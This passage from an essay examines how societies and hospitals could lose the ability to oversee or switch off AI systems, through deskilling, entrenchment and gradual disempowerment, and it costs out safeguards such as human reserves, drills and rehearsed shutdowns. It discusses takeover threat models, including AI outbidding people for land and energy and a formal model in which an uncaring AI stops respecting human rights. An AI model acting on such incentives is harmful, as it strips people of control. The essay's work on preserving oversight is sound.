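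Controlled experiments show that people can do worse soon after AI help ends. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), some participants had AI for 12 maths problems and then lost it for a short test. They solved fewer test problems than people who had always worked alone, and gave up on more. Part of the gap may come from uneven dropout, because people who couldn't do fractions tended to leave the group without AI, while those with AI could submit its answers and stay. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked AI for help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 items a minute unaided, compared with 3.86 for people who hadn't. The researchers randomised the price of help but not its use, so weaker participants may have asked more often.

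*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reviews several such studies and concludes that they don't establish lasting skill loss. They provide more evidence about how AI affects learning. In one trial, programmers with AI learned less about an unfamiliar software library. In another, school students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 did 17% worse in a later exam, but a version that gave hints instead of answers largely removed the harm. A hospital that wants its doctors to be able to take over should therefore worry most about those who have never worked without the system.

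A better test would introduce a tool to teams in random order and then test everyone working without it, as *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) proposes. At the time of the test, some teams would have used the tool for two years and others for six months, so an event like Poland's screening pause would affect both groups and couldn't explain a difference between them.

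### When nobody can afford to switch it off

Even if doctors keep their skills, there may be too few of them to do the work without the AI. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes an organisation in a similar position, which is allowed to shut a system down but can't run essential services without it.

Suppose a system diagnoses 1,000 patients a day, and the hospital's remaining doctors could manage 200. Inspectors discover that the system's error rate has risen from 4% to 12%, while the doctors' rate is 10%. If the hospital switches the system off, the 200 patients who see a doctor will get 20 wrong diagnoses instead of 24, but the other 800 will get no diagnosis that day. The hospital will probably move only 200 patients to the doctors and keep using the system for the rest, even though it knows the system is worse.

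Other organisations can make withdrawal even harder. If insurers pay only for treatments that the system has approved, a hospital that returns to human diagnosis may not get paid. Kuilman compares this entrenchment to a growing snowball, and points to how much would have to change for people to live without cars. One of his remedies is to limit how many people may use a technology. If a system could diagnose at most 60% of patients, there would still be enough doctors to diagnose the other 40%, but patients would lose much of the benefit of the system's accuracy.

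### Could people lose control without anyone taking it?

Whole societies could also lose the ability to take control back, if Kulveit and colleagues are right that institutions serve people largely because they need them. Governments need people to pay taxes. They also need police officers who will obey an order to crush a protest, just as companies need staff who will come to work. If AI did those jobs, neither would have to worry about people refusing. States that live on oil revenue are a partial precedent, since they depend less on taxpayers and tend to be less responsive to them.

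People can lose control even if no AI seeks power. Companies that keep people in charge of decisions may lose business to companies that don't, and governments may face the same pressure from rival states. People may also stop learning skills before AI can do the work. If students expect AI to read scans, fewer will train as radiologists, and hospitals will then need the AI because they can't find radiologists. Companies that profit from automation can spend some of the money on changing laws and public opinion in its favour. In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people grow richer but control less and less of the economy. In the worse one, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until people can't meet their basic needs.

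Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, finds the economic argument for disempowerment unconvincing. People would lose their wages, but some would still own capital, AI could invest it for them, and governments could tax AI systems' earnings. He thinks the more likely danger is that a small group of owners and officials ends up with nearly all the power. If AI were reliably aligned with human interests, that group would have truthful advisers to warn them before they lost control too. He also argues that handing decisions to aligned AI could be very good, and that people can deal with a gradual problem as it emerges.

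Davidson may be right that some people would stay in charge, but that would not help a voter who can't take power back from them. Dealing with the problem as it emerges also requires people who can still judge the AI systems and do without them, so waiting is safe only if people keep those abilities in the meantime.

In *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI*, one of Kulveit's co-authors doubts that loyal AI advisers would be enough. If several local governments, each with an AI diplomat, were in an arms race, the diplomats might negotiate an end to it or find cleverer ways to threaten one another. The co-author is unsure whether such problems get easier or harder when everyone gets smarter together.

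Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues account for feedback that worsens the problem but not feedback that would slow it. People fight back, as English textile workers did in 1811 and Hollywood writers did in their 2023 strike over AI. Countries also differ in their laws and institutions, so a permanent loss of control everywhere at once is less likely. This is a good reason to doubt that the process is inevitable. But strikes work because employers need the strikers, and Kulveit and colleagues expect that need to disappear. If it does, resistance would be most effective early on.

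A legal paper, *How to Count AIs* (2026), replies that people will keep the power to vote and to regulate AI. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) uses a formal model to work out when institutions would protect people from an AI that doesn't care about them. In the model, they do so only while what the AI would lose by doing without people, plus what it would lose by fighting them, is more than the share of resources people need. Suppose people need 10% of what the economy produces. If the AI would lose 6% by doing without them and 5% by fighting them, the total is 11%, and it does better to respect their rights. If the first loss falls to 2%, the total is only 7%, and it no longer does. We can infer little from this about an AI that does care about people, but it shows why the right to vote may not be enough on its own.

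### What does it cost to stay able to decide?

A hospital can keep its doctors in practice by sending some patients to them without the system's help. Suppose it sends a random 5%, the system errs in 4 cases in 100 and the doctors err in 10. The overall error rate is then

0.95 × 4 + 0.05 × 10 = 4.3 in 100.

With 10,000 patients a year, that means 430 errors instead of 400. All 30 extra errors occur among the 500 patients in the reserve, where there are 50 instead of 20.

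Whether the reserve is worth 30 errors a year depends on how likely the hospital is to need it. Suppose the system had to be withdrawn for a year. Doctors who had stayed in practice would make 1,000 errors, while doctors who had not might make 1,600. The reserve would prevent 600 errors in that year and add 30 in every other year, so it would reduce errors on average if the yearly chance of a withdrawal were above about 1 in 20. The 1,600 is invented, and the colonoscopy studies are too uncertain to supply a real figure. A hospital could estimate its own by testing its doctors without the system each year, and van de Sande and colleagues recommend separate audits of performance with and without AI.

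The patients in the reserve take an extra risk mainly for the sake of future patients, so the hospital shouldn't choose them because they are poor or unlikely to complain. It could start with people who prefer a doctor anyway, then invite others at random and tell them both error rates. It could also have the doctor record a diagnosis before anyone sees the system's answer, and ask a colleague to examine any disagreement before treatment begins. These checks would probably prevent many of the 30 extra errors. But a doctor who knows the system will check her may not practise as she would alone. Budzyń and colleagues cite a mammography study in which readers detected less when they expected AI support.

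Drills on past cases put no patient at risk, and they are much better for rare diseases. If a condition affects 1 patient in 1,000, the whole reserve will contain one such patient every two years, but every doctor can work through ten such cases in an afternoon of drills. Pilots practise engine failures in simulators for the same reason. The right answers must come from later tests or outcomes, because doctors who practised on the system's own diagnoses would learn its mistakes. Doctors also can't learn to question or examine a patient from a file.

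If drills alone kept the doctors to 1,200 errors in a year without the system, the live reserve would prevent only 200 more. It would be worth having only if the yearly chance of a withdrawal were above about 1 in 8. A hospital could reasonably use drills for rare and dangerous conditions and live cases for ordinary ones. But nobody has established how much practice is enough. If the Polish decline was real, it happened to doctors who were still doing nearly half their examinations unaided, so doing 5% unaided might not help much.

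The reserve also keeps people skilled, but it doesn't keep enough of them to take back the full workload. If a hospital employs only enough doctors for 500 patients a year, those doctors can't handle 10,000, however well they diagnose.

### Comparing the safeguards

| Safeguard | What it protects against | What it leaves exposed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expiry date | A delegation that continues because nobody reconsiders it | Automatic renewal when there is no alternative |
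| Reserved human capacity | Loss of skill, and of people who can judge the system | A shutdown too large for the remaining staff |
| Competing systems | Failure of one system, or dependence on one supplier | Faults the systems share, and loss of human skill |
| Rehearsed shutdown | Hidden dependencies and plans that don't work | Problems that take weeks to appear |

If a law authorises the liver system for only five years, its supporters need a majority to keep it, rather than its opponents needing one to end it. But a parliament with no other way to allocate livers will renew the law whatever it thinks of the system. The vote should therefore take place at least a year or two before the authorisation expires, and the law could make renewal conditional on a recent test of the alternative.

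Competing systems let a hospital drop one supplier without returning to human diagnosis. Disagreements between the systems can also reveal errors. Suppose two systems are each out of service on 2% of days. If their failures are independent, both will be down on about one day every seven years. If half of each system's failures come from a shared data centre, both will be down nearly four days a year. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* warns that safeguards which look separate can fail together. Two systems trained on the same data may also make the same wrong diagnosis, and their agreement will then reassure people who can no longer check it.

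A rehearsed shutdown tests whether people can manage without the system. The hospital has about 27 patients on an average day. If it has enough doctors to see them all, a day without the system adds about 1.6 errors. Four such days a year would add fewer than 7, much less than the reserve. A rehearsal might show that the pharmacy can't read a handwritten prescription or that only one nurse remembers the old admission procedure. It won't show what happens in the third week of a shutdown, when the doctors are exhausted and the backlog has grown. A hospital that fails the rehearsal should restart the system and fix the fallback before it delegates anything more.

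The reserve and the rehearsals both add errors that a hospital can count every year, while their benefit may not appear for decades. A hospital that drops them will look better in published comparisons, and the competitive pressure that Kulveit and colleagues describe would push others to follow. A regulator could prevent this by requiring every hospital to keep the same reserve and excluding the reserve's patients from the comparisons.
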